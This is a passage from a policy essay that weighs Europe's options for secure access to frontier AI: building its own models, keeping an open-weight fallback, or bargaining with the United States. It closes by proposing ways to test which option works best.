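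Adding a Chinese supplier reduces the risk from Washington but makes the agency dependent on Beijing. A second model protects the agency better if it is open-weight and the agency already runs it, because no government can withdraw that copy.

### Build, prepare a fallback or bargain

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argues that Europe should build its own frontier models and has called leaving them to the United States and China "a fundamental mistake" (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). He argues that the owner of a closed model decides its price, permitted uses and available versions. Europe let American companies own the platforms of the internet age, he says, and now pays American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year. Jarek Kutylowski, head of the German translation company DeepL, agrees that Europe needs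 its own models to keep the income from AI. Mensch would profit from such a policy, but he is right about what owners can do.

The German government has partly sided with Mensch. In November, it presented a plan to help establish at least three leading European AI labs by 2030, according to DCNews. He welcomed the plan but said no country could manage this alone.

The Economist replies that a state-backed attempt to catch up would be "doomed", because an attempt that spends much less than the American leaders isn't credible and governments are bad at choosing risky research. Its example is Quaero, a French and German rival to Google announced in 2005 and now largely forgotten. The magazine prefers building data centres and staying ready to switch to open-weight models. Other opponents of a costly race put more weight on using AI than on having a fallback. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral-Chef*,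 reports that the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, leans towards using AI rather than building frontier models. Max Junestrand, head of the Swedish legal software company Legora, thinks a competitive European frontier lab is unrealistic and sees Europe's opportunity in applications built on bought-in models.

The Economist's objection is strong against a plan to match Anthropic within a few years, but weaker against paying for a model that stays six months or a year behind. While Chinese developers keep releasing better open-weight models, a home-built model would give a European agency little extra control, since the agency can retrain the Chinese models too. If those releases stopped, the home-built model could become the best one available on acceptable terms. The case for building it therefore depends heavily on how likely the releases are to stop.

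A third group would bargain for access. In the Europe 2031 scenario, which Kaltheuner summarises, European models are too far behind to rely on, and Washington and Beijing eventually ban open models. The scenario proposes building so much computing capacity that American developers come to need Europe. In another version, the policy analyst Anton Leicht proposes that Europe supply the factories and industrial data while America supplies the models, according to Caffarra's hostile account, *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026).

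Bargaining could give Europe the strongest models without the cost of training them. A developer with expensive data centres in Europe would also have a reason to lobby against an American cut-off. This protection depends on a cut-off hurting American companies too, rather than on Washington's generosity.

Caffarra (2026) objects in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* that bargaining power depends on being able to switch suppliers. Once a factory has built its operations around one foreign model, she argues, it can't easily switch, and no contract will hold for long as circumstances change. Stanford FSI adds that a country may be able to use its leverage only once, because suppliers will then look for alternatives. It also reports doubts that the United States is a credible long-term partner. Countries without large markets, cheap energy or scarce minerals may have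 little to offer.

Caffarra may overstate the lock-in, because a company can swap a language model more easily than a whole cloud system. Her objection is still a good reason to keep an open-weight model ready before negotiating, so that a government can credibly threaten to leave. Lawfare similarly proposes "AI latency", a middle course between building everything and adopting foreign models with no fallback. But even guaranteed access could leave the developer free to tighten a classifier at any time, unless the agreement also covered notice and the right to object.

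### What would show who is right

A cyber agency could test its dependence on a foreign model by switching it off for two weeks each year. Analysts would use the open-weight fallback on the same kinds of systems. If they found 95% as many serious flaws as they had with the foreign model in a comparable period, the agency could rely on the fallback. If they found only half as many, the government would have to pay for something better or accept the risk. The drill should also test the fallback's safeguards, since a fallback that works only with every classifier off could endanger other countries.

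Researchers could track the gap on such tasks over several years, along with the number of strong models that developers publish. If the gap stayed below six months and developers kept publishing, data centres and a fallback would look like the better choice. Building models at home or bargaining would look better if the gap grew past a year or developers stopped publishing.

The builders' claim should also be tested against what their money buys. If one of Germany's planned labs stayed within a year of the best closed model while spending a tenth as much, The Economist's prediction of failure would look too pessimistic, at least for a country that only wants a reliable substitute. Private customers would be further evidence, since they can leave when a model is poor value, as Ecosia did. If the only users were ministries ordered to buy European models, taxpayers would probably be paying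 a lot for their insurance.

Guaranteed access has to survive a crisis. The clearest evidence would be whether partners with a guarantee keep their access the next time Washington restricts a model. A guarantee that held under two different presidents would deserve more trust than one that neither side had ever found inconvenient. Governments could also check how many safeguard changes their supplier announced in advance and whether it ever altered one because of an objection.
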